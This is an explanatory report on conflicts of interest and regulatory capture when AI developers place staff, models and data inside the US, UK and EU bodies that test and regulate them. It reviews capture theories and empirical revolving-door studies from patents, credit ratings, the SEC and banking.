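# Conflicts of interest when AI developers gain access to the agencies that oversee them

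## How AI developers come to work inside the agencies that oversee them

AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, supply staff, software and confidential information to governments that also test those models, buy them and write rules for them. An overseer is a public body that tests developers, sets standards for them, regulates them or enforces rules against them, whether or not it can keep a product off the market. A developer has access when it has people, models or a data connection inside an overseer. Access can benefit the public, since developers know things about their models that few officials know, but it also creates conflicts of interest.

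A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway an official judgement, whether or not it does. An official who owns shares in a company and must decide whether its product passes a test has a conflict before making any decision, even if the decision is fair. The private interest is often money, but it can also be the hope of a job.

In bribery, someone gives an official a thing of value in return for an official act, and a prosecutor has to prove the exchange. A conflict of interest requires no exchange or bad intent, and the company involved may not even know about it. Testers with no stake in a company can also honestly disagree about whether its model is dangerous. One who sides with the company every time may be wrong, but has no conflict of interest, because the answer doesn't affect their private interests.

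The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the agencies that oversee it, in either direction. Jade Leung, for instance, led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the British government's AI testing body, and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Capture is a much stronger charge. It means that an industry, by its own action, has lastingly diverted an agency's decisions from the public interest to the industry's. An agency can employ many former company staff and still rule against their old employers, so a career like Leung's is not by itself evidence of capture.

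### Who oversees AI developers

The main American AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities to make it industry's main contact in government, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. The current name, in use by October 2026, reflects President Trump's preference for calling all AI "super intelligence."

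CAISSI tests and advises, but its mandate gives it no power to license a model, order a change to it or stop its release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of model abilities that could threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), and helping industry write voluntary standards. The mandate also includes a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so one small office is responsible for both testing American companies and defending them abroad.

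ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. Its lines of authority are also shifting. Officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

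A body without licensing power can still affect a company's business. In March 2026 the centre partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to work out how to evaluate AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov. The way products are evaluated can influence which ones officials buy.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too tests and advises but does not enforce. The institute says it tests leading systems before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds research into solutions. Its advice goes to the top of government, judging by its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

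Members of both Houses of Parliament have pressed ministers about the AI Security Institute's lack of legal powers. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In the Commons, a questioner told the technology minister Kanishka Narayan that voluntary commitments made through the institute were insufficient (Westminster Brief).

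According to the European Commission, its AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so the largest developers could be fined far more than €15 million.

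The Office began using these powers within weeks. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

### Three routes into an overseer

The most familiar route is for company employees to move into government. Some leave the company for good, while others are secondees, who work in government on leave or loan and may return. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, about thirty partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI, can nominate employees to the US Tech Force, a federal scheme aimed mostly at modernising government software. These employees are expected to resign or take unpaid leave while they serve. In December 2025, CAISI was also inviting outside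 experts to apply for federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations through non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

The second route is through a developer's models, which officials use as tools to write code, search files or draft documents. This is separate from testing the models. In October 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would provide up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models) to a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

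HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the lab alongside a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, whose work includes testing leading companies' models. The lab is not itself an overseer, but the government was accepting a gift from developers in the same package that funded tests of their industry.

Data sharing is the third route, and information passes in both directions. In May 2026 CAISSI, then still CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, often with the safeguards against dangerous requests reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also provide for information-sharing and "voluntary product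 improvements", so a developer can expect to learn from the tests. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, which would increase the number of people who handle a company's secrets.

### Why agencies accept the help

Pay is a large part of why agencies bring in staff from the AI developers they oversee. Private companies compete fiercely for AI specialists, and their offers often include stock that vests over several years. Government jobs offer nothing comparable. An engineer who resigns to join an agency may forfeit unvested stock, while one who takes leave may be able to keep it. An agency can therefore find it easier to borrow an engineer than to hire one.

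Hiring is also slow. LawAI puts the usual federal hiring process at about 100 days and a typical security clearance at two to six months or more. Only 7 percent of the federal workforce is under thirty, so agencies have few junior technologists to promote when senior ones leave.

CAISI has also lost staff, including two directors in 2026. The first lost the job in April, within days of getting it. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, Axios' *Scoop* reported. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the centre still had no permanent head in November.

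CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads (an illustrative figure), the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A budget this small makes free help from a developer hard to refuse. However, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so developers do not necessarily want it to stay underfunded.

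More money would solve only part of the problem. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of large public computing facilities. It still counts "privileged access" to companies' development methods among its resources, because developers control access to their unreleased models. In Britain and the United States, testers see these models when the developers agree to show them.

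European officials can demand access, but they have few people to use it. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Four questions for any arrangement

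These shortages explain why an agency might want a developer's help, but a particular offer may still be unsafe to accept. Four questions make a reasonable first check, and an official can usually answer them before calling a lawyer.

1. What does the developer gain? Payment is the obvious answer and may be the least of it. A company may care more about an early look at the agency's test methods, or about an employee who comes back knowing how the agency thinks.
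2. What does this office decide that affects the developer? The question is about the office and not the government as a whole. A secondee who repairs a pension agency's payment software is a long way from any decision about AI companies. Decisions short of a ban count too, such as which models to test first or how to word a standard.
3. How much discretion does the person or tool have? Discretion is room to choose. Someone who runs a fixed test and records the score has little, and someone who decides what score counts as dangerous has a lot. The same goes for software: a model that corrects spelling has less influence than one that picks out the findings for a summary.
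4. Could the agency get the help elsewhere? A university, a non-profit or a permanent hire may do. If so, the case for taking a conflicted source is weak, even when that source is cheaper.

An agency should probably refuse a developer's help when the developer stands to gain a good deal, the office makes decisions about that developer, the role carries wide discretion, and someone else could do the work. If no one else could, refusing may leave the work undone, so the agency has to look for limits that make the help tolerable. In either case, the risk is lower when the role carries little discretion, provided that it stays as narrow in practice as it is on paper.

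### The example agency

A hypothetical example shows how the questions apply. An agency with 40 technical staff tests models from four competing developers, A, B, C and D. One of its engineers is on leave from A, and its staff use A's model to help draft their reports. The developers send the agency confidential material about their models, and the agency sends back test results.

In the engineer's case, A gains an employee who will know the invented agency's methods and people, and the agency's findings affect A and its three rivals. The risk is much greater if the engineer designs the tests, which means judging all four developers, than if the engineer keeps the computers running, which involves little judgement about any of them. The agency could recruit a computer administrator almost anywhere, but someone who has trained a very large model is harder to find outside companies like A,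 B, C and D.

When an agency uses developer A's model to draft its findings, the draft can determine which results come first and how serious they sound, including results about A. Switching to developer B's model would only shift the conflict to B. The agency could instead run a freely downloadable model on its own machines or have its staff write the sensitive passages.

The example agency has the least choice about the data exchange. Each company is the only source of its own unreleased models, so the agency cannot test a model before release without accepting material from a company it judges. It can still decide which of its staff see that material and how much A learns in return.

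## Why access can change what an agency decides

An agency can take on a developer's staff, software and data and still judge that developer fairly. Economists and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about why agencies sometimes fail to judge companies fairly. They disagree about whether officials are swayed by political support, private rewards, a lack of information or the views of the people around them. Access affects decisions at a different step in each explanation, so a safeguard that deals with one problem may do nothing about another.

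### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. At the time, many economists assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list what Stigler thought industries sought from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules on rival or complementary products, and price controls. In return, politicians get campaign money, help at elections, and jobs for party members.

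Companies do well at winning favorable rules because their gains are concentrated while everyone else's losses are spread thinly. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households one dollar a year, and four companies share the money equally. Each company gains $25 million a year, enough to pay a permanent team to defend the rule. Each household would save at most a dollar a year if the rule were repealed, so it has little reason to spend even an evening studying it.

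Access widens this gap from the start, when people learn that a decision is coming. Months before an agency publishes anything, a developer with an employee inside it may learn which test the agency plans to change and who will decide. The developer can then start making its case while the public has nothing to respond to.

Stigler's evidence was weak. He found that American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways with short routes, which compete most directly with trucks, had got their rivals restricted. But states with longer hauls also tend to be thinly populated, so they may have allowed heavier trucks because fewer people were at risk. Within a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents use regulation to keep competitors out. The theory gives good reason to expect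 pressure on an agency, but it doesn't reliably predict whether that pressure will work.

A developer with access to an agency could push for rules that entrench it or for weaker rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Stigler's reasoning to predict that the largest technology companies will shape new AI laws to entrench themselves, and argues for relying on older, general law instead. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes the opposite danger, "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or get agencies to stop enforcing them. An inspector who looks only for rules that shut out small competitors would miss corrosive capture.

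### An agency that can keep quiet

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the agencies that work for them. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory around that distinction in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature wants to regulate a firm but can't see the firm's true costs. It relies on an agency, which sometimes finds out. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found by reporting that it found nothing. The firm profits from the legislature's ignorance, so it has a reason to reward the agency for silence.

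Such a reward is expensive to deliver. A company can't safely hand over cash, so it has to use roundabout means, such as a well-paid job later on, and these cost the company more than they are worth to the official. The most that the official can gain is therefore:

temptation = value of silence to the firm ÷ cost to the firm of each dollar of benefit to the official

Suppose a tester at the hypothetical agency finds that developer A's new model is dangerously good at cyberattacks. Hiding the finding is worth $10 million to A, because publication would delay the launch. If each dollar of benefit to the tester costs A two dollars, A can tempt the tester with up to $5 million in benefits.

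In the model, to outbid A, the legislature would have to pay the tester at least $5 million for reporting the finding, far more than any public salary. Raising the tester's salary would do little, because the tester collects it whether or not they report the finding. A higher salary helps only by giving the tester more to lose if someone discovers that they withheld the finding.

Safeguards therefore have to change the other numbers. If there is an 80 percent chance that a second laboratory would publish the same finding, silence is worth only $2 million to A on average. A ban on later jobs with A could also force the company to use less efficient rewards, which cost it, say, five dollars for each dollar of benefit. These figures are illustrative too.

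| Safeguard | Value of silence to A | Cost to A of each dollar of benefit | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $2 | $5 million |
| Second laboratory | $2 million | $2 | $1 million |
| Ban on later jobs with A | $10 million | $5 | $2 million |
| Both | $2 million | $5 | $400,000 |

Even with both safeguards, the sum is more than most officials earn in a year. The agency can go further by removing the tester's discretion. If the agency must publish every score on a fixed test, the tester can hide much less, so A has much less to gain by paying.

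Laffont and Tirole similarly concluded, in general terms, that the response to the threat of capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. In an earlier version of *The politics of government decision-making*, they reject Stigler's view that the group most willing to pay captures the regulator, and argue that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. Developer B might pay as much to have the finding about A published as A would pay to suppress it, but B would gain little by paying because an agency doing its job would publish the finding anyway.

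Access matters while only a few people know the finding. An engineer on leave from A who sees raw results before the agency's director does could soften them, and A would know whom to reward. The $5 million is the most A could offer, and it doesn't predict whether the engineer would accept. The model assumes that officials would take a large enough payment, but many testers would refuse to hide a dangerous result for any sum.

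### Depending on the company for facts

An official who would never take a reward can still reach the wrong answer for lack of information. Information capture is an agency's dependence on the regulated firm for the facts it needs to judge that firm. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 for one way companies exploit this weakness. American agencies must consider every submission they receive on a proposed rule. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) summarises Wagner's argument that interest groups can exploit this duty by flooding officials with complex material.

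The same thing could happen at the example agency without any ill will. Suppose each of the four developers sends it 2,000 pages about a new model, and a careful reader can check 20 pages a day. Reading everything would take one person 400 working days. The agency will naturally ask someone which pages matter, and the engineer from A is an obvious choice. The engineer may answer honestly and still point colleagues towards the problems A considers important.

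So access affects how the agency sorts the material, before anyone has formed a judgement. Software can affect the sorting too, if the agency uses A's model to summarise the 8,000 pages. Banning officials from later taking jobs with developers wouldn't fix either problem. The agency needs staff who can check the material themselves, or a source of facts that doesn't depend on A.

A company can also get the decision it wants by leaving out information. An agency that sees only what a developer chooses to send may not know what to ask for.

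### Coming to share the industry's view

Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook without weighing it as they would an argument. In his account, people are more likely to accept a position from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

Kwak developed the idea to explain how American bank regulators behaved before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, Citibank then had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

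Access can change an agency's decision without anyone paying officials. Kwak thinks the financial industry persuaded its regulators, partly through social contact, that deregulation served the public. He quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz as saying that officials who mix with bankers come to think that "what's good for Wall Street is good for America."

A secondee from a developer may influence an AI agency through all three channels at once. The agency's testers often have the same training as the secondee, may admire the company's research, and eat lunch with the secondee. This influence builds up over months of ordinary work, so a rule that removes the secondee from one decision about A may come too late to undo it. It is also hard to detect, because a tester can absorb A's view of which risks are far-fetched without owning shares in A or having anything else to report on a disclosure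 form. ProMarket's account of Kwak's theory describes cultural capture as much harder to prove or mitigate than capture through material rewards.

### What it takes to prove capture

These theories make it easy to suspect an agency, and Carpenter and Moss think that people accuse agencies of capture far too readily. They ask anyone who makes the charge to do three things:

1. Define the public interest in the matter, in a way that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
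2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive doesn't meet this standard, since almost any company would like gentler rules. Evidence that a company benefited from a decision doesn't meet it either. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, and later writers blamed incumbent stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer look at the records found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

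Kwak concedes that even the bank regulators are a doubtful case. Their policies look terrible after the crisis, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that a policy was bad when officials chose it. Freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules might have made credit cheaper.

A well-known claim about AI policy has the same problem. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. According to *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), O then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements. This leaves open whether Mistral captured the Act.

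The evidence is strongest on intent and action, because O had a financial interest and lobbied. The public interest is harder to establish. One could argue that Europeans are safer if every developer of powerful models has the same duties, or that they are better off with a strong developer of their own and that heavy duties would crush a young company. Anyone making the charge has to defend the first view against the second.

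Showing a shift is harder still. The Act as passed still covers general-purpose models, so Mistral's side did not get a full exemption. Anyone alleging capture would have to compare successive drafts, find a clause that became weaker, and show that O's lobbying contributed appreciably to the change. European governments that wanted a successful AI company at home had their own reasons to weaken the text. On this evidence, O had a serious conflict of interest, but the charge of capture remains unproved.

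If someone proves capture, the remedy depends on how much damage it does. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. Suppose a testing programme brings the public $50 million in benefits a year and costs $10 million to run. If industry influence wipes out $15 million of the benefits, the public still gains $25 million a year, so it makes sense to repair the programme. If influence wipes out $45 million, the public loses $5 million a year and would be better off closing the programme or starting again. Carpenter and Moss suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare.

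Their standard of proof suits a historian or journalist deciding whether to call an agency captured. An ethics official who waited for that much evidence before limiting a secondee's work would act only after the damage was done. The standard can also miss real harm. If testers drift towards A's outlook without A having tried to influence them, the third condition isn't met, but the agency's decisions are still worse. Conflict-of-interest rules avoid both problems because they apply as soon as the private interest exists.

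### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Researchers have begun to look for these channels in AI policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, research organisations and civil society, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

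| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials see | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
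| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with material | 1 |

These experts worried far more about companies withholding information from regulators than about companies flooding them with it. Some pointed to GPT-4, about which OpenAI had published less than it had about earlier models. Seven raised status as a cultural influence on regulators, but none suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry in the way that Kwak describes for finance. Some didn't see the revolving door as a major issue yet, and others expected it to grow once governments had binding rules to enforce.

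Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, which is known as corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that worries Dickinson. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, but not how much each channel changed policy. The table in front of the interviewees may have influenced their answers. None of them worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews left out the people best placed to describe or dispute the industry's methods. In early 2024 the experts had little to say about enforcement because no one was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Most of the experts did not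 think that American policy was captured.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news stories. Twenty-five came from a collection of stories about capture compiled by experts, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the international AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law.

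They also counted ten revolving-door cases, six of them American, three British and one French. In four of the ten, a public official held a stake in a company while in office. Those four are worth investigating because each involves a specific financial interest that can be checked.

The totals are much less informative. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the stories from the experts' collection and 3 percent of the Reuters stories. This difference has more to do with how the researchers chose the stories and what reporters write about than with how much companies lobbied. Reuters covers summits and lawsuits because they happen in public, while a private conversation between a secondee and a tester would probably never make the news. The researchers also kept only Reuters headlines that contained certain words, such as "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of large technology companies, which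 must have favoured stories about companies in legal trouble.

The labels also required a good deal of judgement. Two people coded each story separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 stories and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion to produce a single list of labels, but another pair of readers might have arrived at a different one.

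News stories also can't supply the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting industry's framing of an issue. A minister who says that regulation slows innovation may have heard it from a lobbyist, or may have read the arguments and found them convincing, and readers can rarely tell which from the story. A report of lobbying doesn't show that the lobbying changed anything, either. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures neither the extent of capture nor its causes. They still want policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than the coding can support.

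### Facts that only the industry has

A defender of access would reply that industry influence can be useful because officials often need what companies know. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, goes further. He argues that in a complicated field, regulators may have to rely on industry in ways that favour it, and the public may still do better than under a ban or no regulation at all.

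One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, described a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who knew a lot about cybercrime. At a hearing, the staffer said, these officials gave Congress useful information along with points that suited the company.

Public comments on proposed policies show some of what companies contribute. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have cited more of it than anyone else's.

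University comments contained about 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, and comments from civil society groups about 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

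The study by Tran and colleagues covers public comments, which anyone can read and answer. A developer with people inside an agency has less need to submit them. Citations are also a rough measure of information, because a company that describes how its own model behaved in a test may have no source to cite and may be telling the agency something that no university knows. The study could not measure what effect the comments had on regulators.

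Still, the results suggest that agencies can get a good deal of their evidence elsewhere. Universities and civil society groups already send in research and legal analysis, often with better references than the companies provide. But they can't send an unreleased model or an account of how a company trained it. The example agency might therefore ask a university to help decide which cyberattacks to test for, and ask developer A only for the model and the facts about it that only A has.

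## What studies of the revolving door have measured

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company can use a well-paid later job to reward an official for keeping quiet. Economists have tested whether officials respond to this incentive by linking their decisions in office to their later jobs. The studies cover patents, securities enforcement, banking and credit ratings, but not AI testing, so their relevance here depends on how closely an AI testing agency resembles the workplaces they examined.

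### What an ambitious official might do

An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on the companies that could offer one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job requires no such agreement, because an official who has watched colleagues leave for industry already knows what conduct leads to an offer.

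The same ambition could make an official stricter. If companies hire former officials for their expertise, an official has good reason to learn the work thoroughly and pursue cases hard, because a tough case shows the other side how capable the official is. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis.

Officials might also favour complicated rules, because people who have mastered a difficult rulebook can sell that knowledge when they leave. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) call this "regulatory schooling" in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. It would burden the public with needless complexity, even if enforcement is strict.

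The same tester at the hypothetical agency could be gentle with developer A, work very hard on the models of B, C and D, and argue for a test procedure that few outsiders could follow. The tester's work would look excellent on average, so a study that averages over everything an official did can miss a favour to one company.

### Favours for a future employer

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

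The study's strictest test compared how each patent examiner treated applications from a future employer and from other firms. It also accounted for some firms doing well with every examiner. The grant rate was still 8.5 percentage points higher for future employers, and up to 11.9 points higher in looser comparisons. A firm that would otherwise have about 67 of every 100 applications granted would have 76 to 79 granted by a future employee.

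The gap could have an innocent explanation. An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm, come to admire it and ask for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks that make this unlikely:

- Examiners were also generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which they might equally have hoped to join. In the strictest comparison, the gap was 5 points.
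- The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed did not.
- Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents. Citations are a common, if rough, measure of quality, and better applications should have produced more of them.

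Patents granted by the examiners who left generally received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better at their jobs except when a possible employer was involved.

The study can't show how much of that general quality came from the hope of a job, or how many good recruits the office would lose if it closed off those jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore don't use their results to recommend a ban.

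### Why the credit-rating studies disagree

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts also judge organisations that may want to hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before leaving, but not of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), which is modest.

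Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's, a large rating agency, who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (securities built from pools of loans) between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later revised the ratings, so she could measure each analyst's accuracy without relying on the analyst's own corrections.

Accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at prestigious investment banks. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78 percent more likely to get one, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The prospect of a job also seems to have made analysts more accurate, by an estimated 38 to 44 percent when the chance of moving to a bank rose by one standard deviation.

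But Kempf also found signs of favours. Although general optimism didn't help an analyst's career, optimism about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job there. ProMarket adds that the quality of analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities fell during their last year at Moody's.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at how analysts treated a company they later joined, while Kempf's main result covers everything an analyst rated. In the 2017 version of her paper, Kempf notes that studies of dealings between an official and a particular future employer tend to find favours, and that broader studies usually don't. Analysts in her sample were almost four times more likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating, so most of them had more to gain from being accurate than from pleasing one bank.

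Kempf compared analysts with their colleagues, so her method would not have revealed it if everyone at Moody's had been too generous. Other researchers have shown that ratings in this market were inflated before the financial crisis. Kempf thinks the revolving door was probably not a major cause, and points to research on other problems, such as the sellers of these securities paying for the ratings. Her results can't rule out an outlook shared by the whole office, which is the danger Kwak calls cultural capture.

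### Prosecutors who were tougher than their colleagues

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, loses many of its lawyers to firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent had gone to private law firms and 58 percent were still at the SEC.

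The researchers judged toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger sums when a case involved money, but otherwise did no better or worse than the rest.

The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC defence. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28 percent more in damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This may be because able lawyers both win more and get better job offers, which the researchers tried to account for by controlling for law school and experience.

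They also found that enforcement was weaker on certain measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only what happens after the SEC files a civil case. A lawyer who wants to help a future employer's client could do more by dropping the investigation before then, and the SEC doesn't release data on dropped investigations. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found none.

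*Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog group POGO, had already criticized academic research that played down the problem for covering only "a sliver of the SEC's work" and leaving out dropped investigations and relief for particular companies. The objection is fair, because the results are good evidence about how lawyers handle a case after filing it but weak evidence about which cases they choose to bring.

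### Complex rules and the value of a former official

Lucca and colleagues studied about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, in the states and years with the most severe enforcement. This fits the idea of regulatory schooling, in which strict regulation makes knowledge of it valuable. If officials won jobs by being lenient, fewer of them should have left for banks when enforcement was strict.

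The test is indirect, and the paper calls it "admittedly naïve". It measures how many people moved and how often regulators punished banks, but not what any individual decided. Severe enforcement is also different from complicated rules, since a simple rule can carry a harsh penalty.

There is better evidence that companies want former officials when regulation grows. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions. When an agency's rules for a firm became more restrictive by one standard deviation, the firm appointed between 10.3 and 28.9 percent more people who had recently left that agency. (Emery and Faccio also studied government contracts, which raise separate problems.)

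This gives officials a motive to write more rules, but they may not act on it. Emery and Faccio cite research by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, which found that agency employees who later moved to the private sector issued fewer rules than those who stayed, and that their rules were cheaper to obey. These results seem to fit leniency better than schooling.

Researchers have also tried to find out what companies want from former officials by looking at what happens after companies hire them. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry on the day it announced that it was hiring a former regulator. In the next quarter, the firm-specific volatility of its share price was about 7.5 percent lower than average, and the firm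 borrowed less. Firms that hired from an agency that didn't regulate them saw no such change.

Shive and Forster concluded that firms often hire former regulators because they see a need to become less risky. But a firm may make such a hire after its regulator has told it to become safer, so the hire may be a sign of the change rather than its cause. The researchers found little evidence of lighter fines in the two years before or after a hire, but they could count only public enforcement, so their data would not include a private conversation that prevented an investigation.

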